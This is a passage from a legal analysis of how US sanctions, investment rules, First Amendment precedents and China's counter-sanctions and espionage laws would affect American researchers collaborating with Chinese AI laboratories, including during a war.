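Private investment falls under separate rules. Since January 2025 the Treasury has prohibited Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop AI for military, intelligence or mass-surveillance use, or that train models with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Investors must report deals involving some less powerful systems. In December 2025 Congress gave these restrictions a permanent basis in the 2026 defense authorization act and allowed the Treasury 450 days to write new regulations.

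S. 321 would add its own investment ban, which differs from the existing rule even though Gupta and Reddie described it as a codification of that rule. The bill has no computing threshold and would cover shares that Americans already own, as well as ordinary loans. But it applies only if the Chinese organization also assists China's policy of using civilian technology for its armed forces, helps develop surveillance, or is "implicated in human rights abuses".

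An American private foundation can currently give $300,000 to a Beijing nonprofit that tests language models for dangerous behavior if OFAC has not blocked the nonprofit and the foundation complies with tax law. Tax law requires the foundation either to establish that the nonprofit is equivalent to an American charity or to supervise how it spends the money. The Treasury's investment rule does not apply because a charitable grant gives the donor no stake or return, and federal grant conditions do not apply because no federal money is involved.

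The same gift would be risky under S. 321. The bill's investment ban would not cover it, but the research ban extends to anyone who helps conduct AI research in China. The foundation could argue that it aided no offense, because the bill does not forbid Chinese citizens in Beijing from doing research. That defense would fail if the grant also paid an American to take part in the study.

A foundation grant for joint work can already conflict with the rules on public funding. If a foundation paid for a study by Berkeley and Fudan, and the Berkeley professor used a research assistant or computing cluster funded by a Pentagon grant, the study could breach that grant's terms. The professor would need to keep the two projects' staff, machines and accounts separate.

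## First Amendment limits on punishing contact

The First Amendment forbids laws "abridging the freedom of speech", and it binds the president as well as Congress. An American charged for emailing someone in Shanghai could therefore argue that the ban was unconstitutional. Her chances would be good if she had sent a published paper, but poor if she had fixed code for a blocked institute.

She could make this argument even if she had never applied for a license. In *Shuttlesworth v. City of Birmingham* (1969), the Supreme Court held that a person may ignore an unconstitutional law requiring a license to speak and raise the First Amendment as a defense. But if the judge upholds the law, she may face up to 20 years in prison. It is safer to sue before speaking and ask a judge to forbid prosecution, as several human rights advocates and law professors did in 2025.

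In either kind of case, much depends on how strictly the judge reviews the ban. A law that restricts speech because of what the speaker communicates is content-based and must pass "strict scrutiny", so the government must prove that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A law that restricts speech only as a side effect of some other aim is content-neutral and faces "intermediate scrutiny". That aim must be important, and the law must not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The government rarely wins under strict scrutiny but often wins under intermediate scrutiny.

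### Mail and journals from China

In 1962 Congress told the Post Office to hold unsealed foreign mail that officials considered "communist political propaganda" until the addressee returned a card asking for it. The following year the Post Office held a copy of the *Peking Review*, a Chinese magazine, addressed to Corliss Lamont, an American who published pamphlets. Lamont sued instead of returning the card.

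The Supreme Court ruled for him without dissent in *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). Justice William Douglas reasoned that having to ask for the mail would deter people from reading it, especially those with sensitive jobs, such as schoolteachers without tenure. The decision rests on the rights of the American reader, so it applies even if the author in Beijing has no rights under the Constitution. The law had exempted sealed letters and mail addressed to universities and scientific institutions, so it hardly affected researchers. A wartime ban on messages to and from Chinese laboratories would go much further.

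Three years later, a federal appeals court in New York reached the opposite result in *Teague v. Regional Commissioner of Customs* (1968), upholding the license requirement for publications under the embargo on China. The court applied intermediate scrutiny because the embargo targeted the flow of dollars and any effect on speech was "only incidental". The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

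The law in *Lamont* singled out mail for its political message, while the embargo in *Teague* covered Chinese tea and textiles as well as magazines. *Teague* would therefore support a wartime ban on paying for a subscription to a Shanghai journal, but it offers little support for a ban on reading the journal free online, since China would earn nothing from the reader.

Another appeals court followed this approach when it ruled in 2008 on a suit by professors against a Treasury rule. The rule required most American study programs in Cuba to last at least ten weeks, which ended many shorter courses. The professors lost because the court saw the rule as a limit on spending in Cuba, not on what anyone could teach there.

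### Whether source code is speech

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written and a paper explaining it. The government told him he needed an export license. In 1999 a federal appeals court held 2–1 that his source code was protected speech, because programmers use code to express ideas to one another. It also held that the licensing rules were an unlawful "prior restraint", a requirement to get permission before speaking. The court found that the rules gave officials almost unlimited discretion and didn't give applicants a firm deadline or review by a court.

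That decision is no longer binding, because the full appeals court withdrew it to rehear the case. The government then relaxed its encryption rules in January 2000. That April, a different appeals court also held that the First Amendment protects source code, because it is a means of exchanging ideas about programming. The case, *Junger v. Daley*, concerned a law professor who wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The court added that the government may still regulate what code does, subject to intermediate scrutiny.

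*Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001) shows how much that qualification can matter. A hacker magazine had posted a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. A federal appeals court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order to take it down, because Congress had aimed the law at the program's function.

A researcher who published training code that others could read, criticize and learn from would have a good argument for First Amendment protection under *Junger*. The argument would be weaker for model weights, which are billions of numbers that no human can read as an explanation. Developers do choose the data and training methods that shape a model's answers, and a court might find some expression in those choices. No court appears to have decided whether the First Amendment protects model weights.

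### Expert advice to a listed terrorist group

The strongest precedent for prosecutors is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to knowingly give a foreign terrorist organization "material support", which includes training and expert advice. A group of Americans wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), an armed group in Turkey that the State Department had listed as a terrorist organization, to use international law to settle disputes peacefully and to petition the United Nations. The Supreme Court held 6–3 that the government could forbid this.

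The majority agreed that the law regulated speech because of its content. The plaintiffs could say some things to the PKK but could not teach it a "specific skill" or pass on advice drawn from "specialized knowledge". The Court reviewed the law closely but upheld it. Congress had found that any contribution to such groups helps their violence, and the Court accepted the government's argument that even peaceful training could free resources for attacks and make the group look legitimate.

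The Court's limits on its ruling are just as important for researchers. Americans remained free to write and speak in the PKK's favor and even to join it. The law covered only speech they directed to the group or produced under its direction or in coordination with it. The Court warned that it was not approving a ban on independent speech, even if that speech benefited terrorists.

Much research collaboration falls on the wrong side of that line, because teaching a laboratory to stabilize a training run transfers a specific skill, and planning an experiment together is coordination. But a Chinese university is a different kind of organization from the PKK, and the government would need evidence that helping the university with harmless work contributes to the danger.

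### The International Criminal Court cases

The best recent test of that requirement comes from sanctions on the International Criminal Court (ICC), which tries people for war crimes and other atrocities. On February 6, 2025, Donald Trump used IEEPA to sanction its prosecutor, Karim Khan, over the court's investigations of Americans and Israelis. The order banned services "by, to, or for the benefit of" Khan or anyone else blocked under it. A sanctions order against a Chinese laboratory would probably use the same phrase.

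Two American human rights advocates, Matthew Smith and Akila Radhakrishnan, stopped working with Khan's office at once. Smith had been giving it evidence of crimes against the Rohingya minority in Myanmar, and Radhakrishnan had been helping it investigate the Taliban's violence against Afghan women. That July, Judge Nancy Torresen of the U.S. District Court for the District of Maine issued an *Order on Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025) that barred the government from penalizing them for such "speech-based services" while the case continued.

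Torresen found that the order probably failed even intermediate scrutiny. The government wanted to protect American and allied personnel from prosecution, but it could not explain how a ban on evidence about Myanmar would help. She contrasted the order with earlier sanctions that courts had upheld because they stopped money from reaching terrorists.

Twelve days later, in *Rona v. Trump*, Judge Jesse Furman (2025) permanently protected two law professors. Lisa Davis had advised Khan's office on crimes of gender persecution. Gabor Rona had filed briefs supporting the office, and after the order he stopped expressing certain opinions about the ICC in class. Furman applied strict scrutiny because, as in *Humanitarian Law Project*, whether the professors could speak depended on what they said. He concluded that the ban covered much speech unrelated to its purpose, including help with prosecutions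 that the United States had supported.

The government had cited an OFAC statement that it does not sanction people for protected speech. Furman replied by quoting an earlier Supreme Court case, which said that the First Amendment "does not leave us at the mercy of noblesse oblige". A researcher could make the same argument if the Treasury imposed a broad ban on contact with China but promised to enforce it reasonably.

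The government also conceded that the order might forbid a legal brief written at Khan's request and in coordination with him. It argued that IEEPA's exemption for informational materials does not cover "bespoke" works or interactive training, which is much the same line the court drew in *Amirnazmi*. Furman protected the professors' training work anyway, on constitutional grounds.

Neither judge struck down the sanctions. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law stressed that Torresen's ruling did not lift sanctions on any foreigner. Furman's order protects only Rona and Davis. A professor at Berkeley could cite both decisions but would still have to bring her own case.

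The White House told the Washington Examiner that it looked forward to overturning the Maine ruling on appeal (*Judge partially blocks Trump order targeting International Criminal Court*). The case has nevertheless continued before the trial court, where a judge refused to dismiss it on September 28, 2026 (ACLU, *Smith v. Trump*). Furman's court entered final judgment in August 2025 (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Rona v. Trump*). Davis's survey of the litigation a year later, *New International Criminal Court Sanctions and the Threat to U.S. Democracy* (Just Security), mentions no appeal from that judgment.

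In a third case, the government avoided a ruling by granting a license. Eric Iverson, an American who prosecutes crimes in Darfur for the ICC, sued in May 2025, and little more than a week later the Treasury licensed him to continue his work. During a conflict with China, officials could likewise license anyone with a sympathetic case, which would leave the general ban in place and give other researchers no precedent to rely on.

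The government has had more success against a foreign speaker. It sanctioned Francesca Albanese, an Italian expert for the United Nations, after she urged the ICC to prosecute Israelis and Americans. Her husband and daughter sued, and in May 2026 a federal judge in Washington blocked the sanctions. According to the ACLU's *Plaintiffs Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026), the judge found that the licensing scheme injured the daughter's constitutional rights even though OFAC had given her a limited license.

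The U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit largely suspended that ruling on June 15 in *Cali v. Trump* (2026). In a concurring opinion, two of the three judges reasoned that the First Amendment does not protect what foreigners say abroad. They thought it made no difference that Albanese had once lived in Washington and still owned an apartment there. The appeal was still pending in late August, according to Just Security.

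On that view, a researcher in Shanghai could not use the First Amendment to challenge American sanctions on her for something she wrote there. Her American co-author could still bring a claim, because he has First Amendment rights, including the right under *Lamont* to receive her work. A Chinese student in Boston could also bring a claim, because the Constitution gives foreigners inside the United States considerable protection.

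Later suits ask for broader relief. Two advocacy groups sued in July 2026, arguing that the ICC sanctions impede their work on Palestinian human rights, according to JURIST's *US advocacy organizations sue Trump administration, allege ICC sanctions violate First Amendment* (2026). Just Security reported that both had asked OFAC whether their plans were lawful and had received no answer. In August, four organizations, including Human Rights Watch, asked a New York court to strike down the sanctions altogether. They then asked the court to suspend the sanctions while the case proceeds, and the timeline in the Center for Constitutional Rights' *American Friends Service Committee, et al. v. Trump, et al* shows no decision on that request.

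### How a war would strengthen the government's case

The government lost to Smith and Rona mainly because its ban did not match its aim. In a war with China, the aim would be much broader. Officials could argue that any technical help to a Chinese institute frees its engineers for military work. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument about support for the PKK's peaceful projects. Officials could also back their claim with intelligence about particular laboratories, whereas Furman found that the government had given him no comparable record.

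That argument would be most convincing for a laboratory that writes software for the Chinese navy and least convincing for a group that studies crop disease, but a ban on helping anyone in China would cover both. A presidential order would be more likely to survive in court if it named institutes and forbade particular kinds of help than if it outlawed all scientific contact.

Judges defer to the executive on national security even in peacetime. In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), the Supreme Court upheld the law banning TikTok unless it was sold, relying on the government's prediction that China might exploit data on 170 million Americans. The Court assumed that the law burdened speech but applied only intermediate scrutiny. In the Albanese case, the two concurring judges gave great weight to the president's foreign-policy interests when they suspended the trial judge's order. A researcher who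 won protection from a trial judge during a war could lose it within weeks.

But courts do not always defer to the government in wartime. In 1971, during the Vietnam War, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the war. It had been far more deferential in 1919, when it upheld prison sentences for people who had opposed the First World War in leaflets and speeches. The Court has since given political speech much greater protection, but it has never had to apply its modern rules in a declared war.

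A declared war would test how those rules apply to section 3(c) of TWEA, which requires official consent for any message to an enemy. Because the ban applies regardless of a message's content, the government could call it content-neutral and ask for intermediate scrutiny. It could also argue that censors need to see even friendly letters because a spy might hide information in one. The defense would object that the statute, much like the encryption rules in Bernstein's case, sets no standards for granting consent and no deadline for an answer.

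S. 321, the Senate bill on joint AI research, could face a stricter test even though it restricts fewer subjects. It would forbid Americans to transfer information about AI research but not about other subjects, so a court would have good reason to treat the ban as content-based and apply strict scrutiny. The bill would be hard to defend under that test because it has no exception for published work.

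### A paper, a warning and a debugging session

An American who publicly posts a paper online about detecting deception in language models is speaking independently to the whole world, and *Humanitarian Law Project* gives no support for punishing that speech. The government would need an exceptional reason, such as a realistic danger that the paper would help someone build a weapon. In 1979 a federal judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after other publications printed similar material.

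E-mailing the same paper to a colleague in Shanghai is easier to forbid because the speech is directed to one person. But if the colleague can download the paper anyway, a ban on the e-mail achieves almost nothing, and even intermediate scrutiny requires a law to advance its purpose. A paper written jointly with the colleague is harder to protect because coauthors coordinate by definition. *Rona* supports the American's right to contribute, since Davis had drafted policy for Khan's office, but a wartime court might find *Humanitarian Law Project* the closer precedent.

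A private safety warning is the hardest case. Suppose an American discovers that a blocked Chinese laboratory's model will explain how to make a dangerous pathogen, and writes to warn the laboratory. The laboratory didn't ask for the warning or help write it, but the warning is still speech to a listed organization, and it may draw on specialized knowledge.

The defense could argue that the warning protects Americans too, so punishing it would undermine the government's purpose. Torresen and Furman both rejected the ICC order as applied to speech that had little connection to the harm the order was meant to prevent. Prosecutors would reply that making the model safer also makes it more useful, perhaps to the Chinese army. The defense would be strongest if the message only described the danger and urged the laboratory to withdraw the model. Each instruction for fixing the flaw would weaken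 the defense, especially if the American stayed in contact to help. Publishing the warning would improve her legal position but might also show criminals how to misuse the model.

A constitutional defense of joint debugging would probably fail if the Chinese partner was a blocked laboratory with military ties. The American would be using specialized skill, at the laboratory's request, to make its software work. *Junger* protects code as a way of expressing ideas, but the government would be objecting to the service and to what the repaired program could do. If the partner was an ordinary university and the program classified galaxies, a court might well find the ban too broad.

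The same repair would be better protected if the American posted it to a public open-source project that the laboratory happened to use, because she would be publishing a correction for everyone. This assumes that the laboratory had not asked her for it.

### The Logan Act and treason

Political opponents of contact with China might also accuse researchers of violating the Logan Act or committing treason. Either charge would be very hard to prove based on ordinary scientific discussion.

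Congress passed the Logan Act in 1799 after George Logan, a Philadelphia doctor, went to Paris on his own initiative to ease a crisis with France. The Act applies only to American citizens. It forbids them, without US authority, to communicate with a foreign government or its agents in order to influence that government's conduct in a dispute with the United States or to "defeat the measures" of the United States. The maximum prison term is three years. Prosecutors have obtained only two indictments under it, in 1803 and 1852, and no convictions. A federal judge suggested in 1964 that the Act might be too vague to be constitutional.

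A conversation about training methods with a professor in Hangzhou is not an attempt to influence a government in a dispute. Unofficial talks with Chinese officials come closer to one. If, during a war, an American scientist urged China's foreign ministry to reject a US proposal on military AI, the Act's wording would cover that conduct, though a prosecution would still face strong First Amendment objections.

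The Constitution defines treason as levying war against the United States or "adhering to their Enemies, giving them Aid and Comfort". For a conviction, it requires a confession in open court or testimony from two witnesses to the same overt act. The accused must owe allegiance to the United States and must intend to betray it. In 2006 Adam Gadahn, an al-Qaeda spokesman, became the first American charged with treason in more than 50 years. The Supreme Court last upheld a treason conviction in 1952.

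Even meeting an enemy agent is not treason in itself. In *Cramer v. United States* (1945), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of Anthony Cramer, a German-born American who had met two Nazi saboteurs in New York. FBI agents had watched the men drink and talk but could not show that the meetings helped the saboteurs. Two years later the Court upheld the conviction of a father who had sheltered his son, another of the saboteurs, and helped him seek work at a factory that made bombsight parts.

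A scientist who repaired a targeting system for the Chinese navy in wartime, intending to help China win, could be guilty of treason. If the scientist only discussed a published paper with a friend in Shanghai out of scientific curiosity, the prosecution could not plausibly call the discussion aid to the enemy, and the scientist would lack the intent to betray that treason requires.

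## China's counter-sanctions laws

An American university that drops a partner in Shanghai because of US sanctions may be breaking Chinese law. Since 2020 Beijing has issued rules that punish foreigners for taking part in sanctions against China and forbid people to carry them out. The usual penalties are lawsuits, fines and exclusion from China rather than prison.

### The Unreliable Entity List and the Blocking Rules

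In September 2020, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) issued the *Provisions on the Unreliable Entity List*, which let the government blacklist a foreign company, organization or individual that endangers China's sovereignty, security or development interests. The government can also blacklist one that stops normal dealings with a Chinese party, or discriminates against it, if this violates "normal market transaction principles" and does serious damage. An American laboratory that cancelled a paid research contract with a Chinese university might meet that test. A professor who stopped answering a Chinese colleague's e-mails probably would not, because there was no transaction to break off.

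China's Blocking Rules, formally the Ministry of Commerce's *Rules on Counteracting Unjustified Extra-territorial Application of Foreign Legislation and Other Measures* (January 2021), are aimed at people who obey foreign sanctions. The ministry can issue a prohibition order that bars those it covers from complying with a foreign measure. But the rules apply only when the measure stops Chinese people or organizations from dealing with a third country. They would not apply if Washington forbade Americans to work with a Shanghai institute, because no third country would be involved, but they could apply if a Canadian university dropped the institute for fear of American penalties.

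### The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law

The Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law (AFSL) of June 2021 covers "discriminatory restrictive measures" that a foreign state takes against Chinese citizens and organizations, even when no third country is involved. A US order blocking a Chinese institute could easily count as one. An export rule that treats every country alike would be harder to call discriminatory.

Article 12 of the Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law matters most to researchers. As translated in Registration China's *Anti–Foreign Sanctions Law of PRC*, it says no organization or individual may "execute or assist in executing" a foreign country's discriminatory restrictive measures against Chinese citizens or organizations. A Chinese citizen or organization whose rights are harmed as a result can sue to stop the conduct and recover losses. The article does not require the government to issue an order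 first, so a university could be liable without any warning. The law does not specify the burden of proof or the kind of damages a court can award, according to the Canadian government's Trade Commissioner Service's *Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law*.

The rest of the law covers countermeasures, which are China's own sanctions. Departments of the State Council, China's cabinet, can impose them on anyone who directly or indirectly helps to draft, decide on or implement a discriminatory measure. The departments can also sanction a target's spouse and direct relatives, and an organization that the target helps to run. Everyone in China must comply with the countermeasures. According to the law firm Gide (2021), that duty also applies to the Chinese branches of foreign organizations and to foreigners who are only visiting.

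In March 2025 the State Council issued implementing rules under which officials may ban a target from cooperating with people in China in education, science, technology and other fields. Officials may also forbid people to send data to the target. Someone in China who ignores a countermeasure can lose the right to send data abroad or to leave the country.

### The two orders of April 2026

The State Council published two more regulations in April 2026. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Regulations on Countering Foreign Extraterritorial Jurisdiction* (2026) found that they mostly reorganized and strengthened existing powers.

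Order 834, which protects China's industrial and supply chains, lets officials investigate a foreigner who breaks off normal transactions with Chinese parties, discriminates against them, or threatens substantial damage to a supply chain. The order does not define "industrial chain", but CMS's *China Releases Key Regulations to Safeguard Industrial and Supply Chain Security* reads the term as including research and development. An American company that withdrew its engineers from a joint chip-design project could therefore face an investigation. The order also repeats existing bans on unlawfully collecting supply-chain information. A think tank would need to consider these bans before surveying Chinese laboratories about their stocks of AI chips.

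Order 835 deals with "improper extraterritorial jurisdiction", which roughly means a country applying its law to conduct that has too little connection with it. The Ministry of Justice leads the assessment of whether a measure is improper. Once the ministry identifies an improper measure, nobody may implement it or help others implement it. The ministry can also send a prohibition order to a particular person or organization. Lawyers at the Chinese firm Global Law Office explain in CTILS's *Legislative Restraint and Administrative Buffering* (2026) that someone who breaches only the general ban risks a lawsuit, while someone who defies a prohibition order also risks administrative penalties.

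The same order creates a Malicious Entity List for foreigners who promote or take part in improper measures. The Global Law Office lawyers expect it to be used mostly against politicians, think tanks, scholars and advisers rather than businesses. The word "promote" does not appear in the AFSL, and Debevoise's *China's New Blocking and Supply Chain Regulations* (2026) suggests that it covers lobbying. An American scholar who urged Congress to punish foreign companies for working with a Chinese AI laboratory might therefore qualify for the list, even if the scholar had never had a Chinese partner.

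| Instrument | Who decides | Who is bound, and to what | Main penalties | Can a private party sue? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable Entity List (2020) | A group of central departments with its office at MOFCOM | Foreigners must not endanger China's interests or cut off Chinese parties improperly | Bans on trade, investment and entry; loss of work permits; fines | The provisions create no right to sue |
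| Blocking Rules (2021) | A group of departments led by MOFCOM | Chinese citizens and organizations, including foreign companies' Chinese subsidiaries, must not follow a measure that MOFCOM has blocked | Warnings, orders to correct the conduct, and fines with no stated maximum | Yes |
| AFSL (2021) and 2025 rules | State Council departments | Nobody may implement a discriminatory foreign measure; everyone in China must respect countermeasures | Visa bans, frozen property, bans on cooperation, fines | Yes |
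| Order 834 (2026) | State Council departments | Foreigners must not disrupt Chinese supply chains improperly; everyone in China must respect countermeasures | Bans on trade, cooperation, entry and work; exit bans for people in China who disobey | The order does not appear to create a right to sue |
| Order 835 (2026) | The Ministry of Justice, with other departments | Nobody may implement a measure that the ministry has identified as improper | Listing; fines and limits on trade, data and travel for defying a prohibition order | Yes |

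### The first orders

On May 2, 2026, MOFCOM used the Blocking Rules for the first time. OFAC had blocked five Chinese refineries for allegedly buying Iranian oil, which made Iran the third country that the rules require. The ministry ordered that the American sanctions "shall not be recognized, enforced or observed" (translation from Geopolitechs, *China Uses Blocking Law for First Time to Counter U.S. Sanctions*, 2026). A bank in Shanghai that froze a refinery's account because of the SDN listing would now violate Chinese law.

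Lawyers disagree about whether the order binds Americans living in China. Squire Patton Boggs' *China Issues Its First Blocking Order* concludes that it binds an American company's Chinese subsidiary but not an American executive who works there. Debevoise's *China Triggers Its Counter-Sanctions and Anti-Extraterritorial Jurisdiction Regulations* (2026) counts foreign nationals in China among those bound. The Blocking Rules favor the narrower reading on fines, because the penalty article mentions only Chinese citizens and organizations. But the article on lawsuits covers any "person" who complies with a blocked measure.

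Within days, Secretary of State Marco Rubio warned that anyone who obeyed the Chinese order, including foreign banks, could face secondary sanctions, which punish foreigners for dealing with a sanctioned party. Donald Trump later indicated that he was considering lifting the sanctions on the refineries, according to media reports cited in Morrison Foerster's *Developments of China’s Counter-Sanctions Regime in 2026* (2026).

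On May 15 the Ministry of Justice used Order 835 for the first time, against a European Union investigation into whether foreign subsidies had given Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, an unfair advantage. The EU had reportedly demanded extensive records from Chinese banks, and the ministry forbade anyone to assist with the demands it considered improper. It did the same on August 19 for an EU investigation of the online retailer JD.com. According to CMS's *State Council Decree 835*, the August announcement tried to stop only the gathering of information inside China, not the investigation itself. By then the government had not publicly issued a prohibition order under Order 835 or put anyone on the Malicious Entity List.

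### The Haiyue and Wingtech lawsuits

Companies have also begun to use these laws. In July 2023, Haiyue Energy, a state-controlled company, tried to send about $40 million through two American banks to an oil trader in Hong Kong, but the banks never completed the transfers. In February 2024, OFAC blocked the trader as an alleged front for Iran's Revolutionary Guards. That May, the banks told Haiyue that they had frozen the money or released it to OFAC.

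Haiyue sued the banks' Chinese subsidiaries in Beijing and Shanghai in February and March 2026, seeking about $40 million plus interest. It argues that the banks helped carry out discriminatory measures against a Chinese company, although OFAC had never sanctioned Haiyue itself. Both cases were still pending in July. If Haiyue wins, a Chinese university could bring a similar claim over money it loses because an American bank freezes its partner's grant.

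A larger claim involves Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker owned by the Chinese firm Wingtech. In September 2025 the Dutch government took powers to block decisions at Nexperia. A Dutch court then suspended its chief executive and put nearly all of Wingtech's voting rights under an administrator. In May 2026 Wingtech sued Nexperia and its senior executives in China for 8 billion yuan, or about $1.2 billion. It also asked the court to order the defendants to help end the Dutch measures or, failing that, to transfer all of Nexperia's shares back to Wingtech. Morrison Foerster reported no judgment in this case either. Because Wingtech is suing executives as well as the company, the case may show how willing Chinese courts are to hold managers responsible for obeying a foreign government.

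### A Beijing office, a conference and a co-author

Suppose an American AI company has a separately incorporated subsidiary in Beijing that tests language models with a Shanghai institute. OFAC blocks the institute, and the company's headquarters tells the subsidiary to end the project. If the subsidiary complied, it would risk a lawsuit under Article 12, even though IEEPA sanctions generally do not bind foreign subsidiaries. Its Chinese staff might be able to continue the project if they used no American help or controlled technology, but the company might still fear secondary sanctions.

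The conflict is harder to avoid if the Beijing office is a branch of the American company rather than a separate company, because US sanctions then bind the office directly. Continuing the project violates American law, and stopping because of the sanctions may violate Chinese law. IEEPA's good-faith defense would not help the branch against a claim in Beijing.

A scientific society with a branch in China could face the same problem. If its Beijing staff cancelled the conference registrations of researchers from a blocked institute, they would help implement the American measure. The researchers could claim their travel costs fairly easily, but a court would struggle to value a lost chance to publish. If American law had allowed the society to review their papers all along, as OFAC's 2004 letter to IEEE suggests, the society would have broken Chinese law for no legal benefit. Chinese scientific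 bodies responded to the NeurIPS rule in March 2026 with a boycott, but an organizer with staff and a bank account in Beijing would also risk lawsuits.

Chinese researchers can break these rules too. For example, a professor in Hangzhou might be writing a paper with colleagues at Berkeley and at a blocked institute in Shanghai. If Berkeley's lawyers object and she removes the Shanghai colleague's experiments and name, he could argue that she helped implement a foreign measure that damaged his rights. She would have a good defence if the experiments were faulty, but an e-mail saying she removed them "because of the sanctions" would be strong evidence for him.

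It is less clear whether Article 12 covers American grant conditions, because a university that ends a partnership to keep its Pentagon funding is accepting a condition rather than obeying a general ban. Yet the condition singles out Chinese institutions by name, and MOFCOM has already objected to the Pentagon's pressure on universities. A Chinese court might well treat the Pentagon's list as a discriminatory measure.

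American universities increasingly have to ask their Chinese partners about military ties and funding to satisfy federal agencies. If the Ministry of Justice issued an order similar to the Nuctech order declaring those demands improper, a Chinese partner could not answer them without permission, and the American university might be unable to certify that the project met its grant terms.

### What could happen to a named researcher

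Beijing does not appear to have listed a university or a scientific society under these laws, but it has punished scholars and research institutes. In March 2021, before the AFSL existed, it sanctioned the Mercator Institute for China Studies in Berlin and Jo Smith Finley, a Newcastle University academic who studies the Uyghurs. In April 2023 it took countermeasures against the Hudson Institute, an American think tank, and the Reagan Presidential Library after they hosted Taiwan's president. Chinese universities had to restrict exchanges and cooperation with both. In October 2025 MOFCOM put TechInsights, a Canadian company that dismantles computer chips to analyze them, on the Unreliable Entity List and barred people in China from sending it data.

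An American AI researcher on the countermeasure list could face all of these restrictions. China could deny her a visa for a conference in Hangzhou. It could freeze her Chinese bank account and any royalties or patents she had in China, since the 2025 rules count intellectual property as property. A ban on cooperation would prevent her Chinese colleagues from writing papers with her, even if the US government had no objection. Unlike IEEPA, the AFSL has no exemption for publications or personal messages, so her colleagues could not be sure they were allowed even to review her work. They could ask the department that imposed the ban for permission.

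Listing an institute could affect many more people. A cooperation ban on a large American laboratory would stop its joint projects in China, so even staff who had nothing to do with the original dispute would lose their Chinese partners. Officials could extend the measures to other organizations that the laboratory controls or helped to set up. They could also act against a laboratory because its director was on the list, although the law requires a separate decision for this.

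### Selective use and disputed reach

These laws create no right to collaborate. An American who ends a project because the grant has run out or the results are poor has not implemented a foreign measure. A Chinese researcher could not use Article 12 to stop her university from cancelling a joint study for its own reasons. Sanctions also make some projects impossible. A Global Law Office lawyer wrote in CTILS's *Ministry of Commerce Issues Blocking Order Against U.S. SDN Sanctions* (2026) that ending a contract that nobody can in fact carry out normally does not violate the May 2 order. He sees the order as a warning to companies that refuse business they could have done. By the same reasoning, a Chinese team that had lost its only source of computing power could stop an experiment, but it should not also refuse to discuss the results.

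China has used these powers sparingly. MOFCOM waited more than five years before issuing its first order under the Blocking Rules, and it has said that the Unreliable Entity List targets only "a very small number of foreign entities". China may be less restrained in a war over Taiwan. The law firm Fangda found that China had enforced the AFSL mostly against foreign interference over Taiwan, Xinjiang and Tibet, so an American institute that helped to design wartime sanctions would be an obvious target.

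It is unclear how far the laws reach outside China. Article 12 of the AFSL has no geographical limit, and Mondaq's *China Further Formalizes Its Anti-Foreign Sanctions Legal Arsenal* explains that Chinese parties can sue organizations and individuals abroad. Debevoise says Order 835 arguably applies outside China too, but doubts that it places clear duties on people there. US regulation of conduct within the United States is also a weak example of "extraterritorial" jurisdiction, since a US rule on what a professor may do in Berkeley has an obvious connection with the United States.

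The practical risk depends largely on what a person or institution has in China. An American court would be very unlikely to enforce a Chinese judgment that penalized someone for obeying American law. A professor with no property, relatives or travel plans in China could probably ignore such a judgment, but if a university had a campus in Shanghai, a Chinese court could seize its money there and officials could stop its staff from leaving the country.

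## China's rules on espionage, secrets, technology exports and travel

China's counter-sanctions laws can penalize someone for breaking off contact with a Chinese partner, while its security laws can penalize the contact itself, sometimes with prison. None of these laws forbids a Chinese researcher to talk to an American. The risk depends on what information they share, and the researchers may not know beforehand whether the authorities will consider it sensitive.

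### The Counter-Espionage Law

China revised its Counter-Espionage Law in April 2023, and the new version took effect that July. Its definition of espionage covers much more than working for a foreign intelligence agency. According to China Daily's translation, *Counterespionage Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), it is also espionage for any foreign institution or individual to steal, spy out, or illegally buy or provide state secrets, intelligence, or other documents and data "related to national security or interests". Anyone in China who colludes with the foreign party, which could be an American university, also commits espionage.

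According to Mondaq, one of the main changes to the law in 2023 was to protect documents and data that are not state secrets. The law does not define national security or interests, but the word "illegally" narrows the offense. A Shanghai researcher breaks no rule by e-mailing a public set of test questions to Berkeley. Sending an unpublished record of faults in the city's power grid would be far riskier, especially if the researcher's employer had told staff to keep it private.

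Even when espionage is too minor to count as a crime, state security officers can detain a person for up to 15 days and fine them up to 50,000 yuan (about $7,500), or more if they profited. An institution can be fined 500,000 yuan. The Ministry of State Security can order a foreigner who violates the law to leave China. According to China Daily's text of the law, a foreigner the ministry deports cannot return for ten years, and the ministry's decision is final.

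Officers investigating espionage can inspect phones and laptops with the approval of a city-level security chief. They can question a suspect for up to 24 hours in a complex case, and people with relevant information must provide it. They can also stop any suspect, including an American visitor, from leaving the country. The ministry can impose an exit ban on a Chinese citizen who "may" harm national security after leaving, even if it doesn't suspect a past offense.

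Every employer in China must take precautions against espionage and educate its staff about them. Organizations that the state considers especially vulnerable have further duties, such as isolating confidential work and supervising former employees during a confidentiality period. If an employer neglects these duties and harm results, officials can issue a warning and discipline the managers responsible. A dean at a Chinese university therefore has a reason to refuse a joint project with Americans even if no law forbids it.

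When the legislature passed the revision, the state-run newspaper China Daily presented it as necessary for counter-espionage work in a "new era" (Cao 2023, *Counter-Espionage Law revised to safeguard national security*). A year later Global Times, also state-run, credited the law with helping to stop foreign operations, including one by Britain's MI6 (Liu 2024, *Numerous espionage activities thwarted since Counter-Espionage Law revision*).

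### State secrets and work secrets

The State Secrets Law, which China revised in 2024, lists science and technology among the fields in which officials can declare information secret. Lexis China's *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) translates the three levels of secrecy as "top secret", "secret" and "confidential". The law defines even the lowest level as information whose leak would harm national security and interests.

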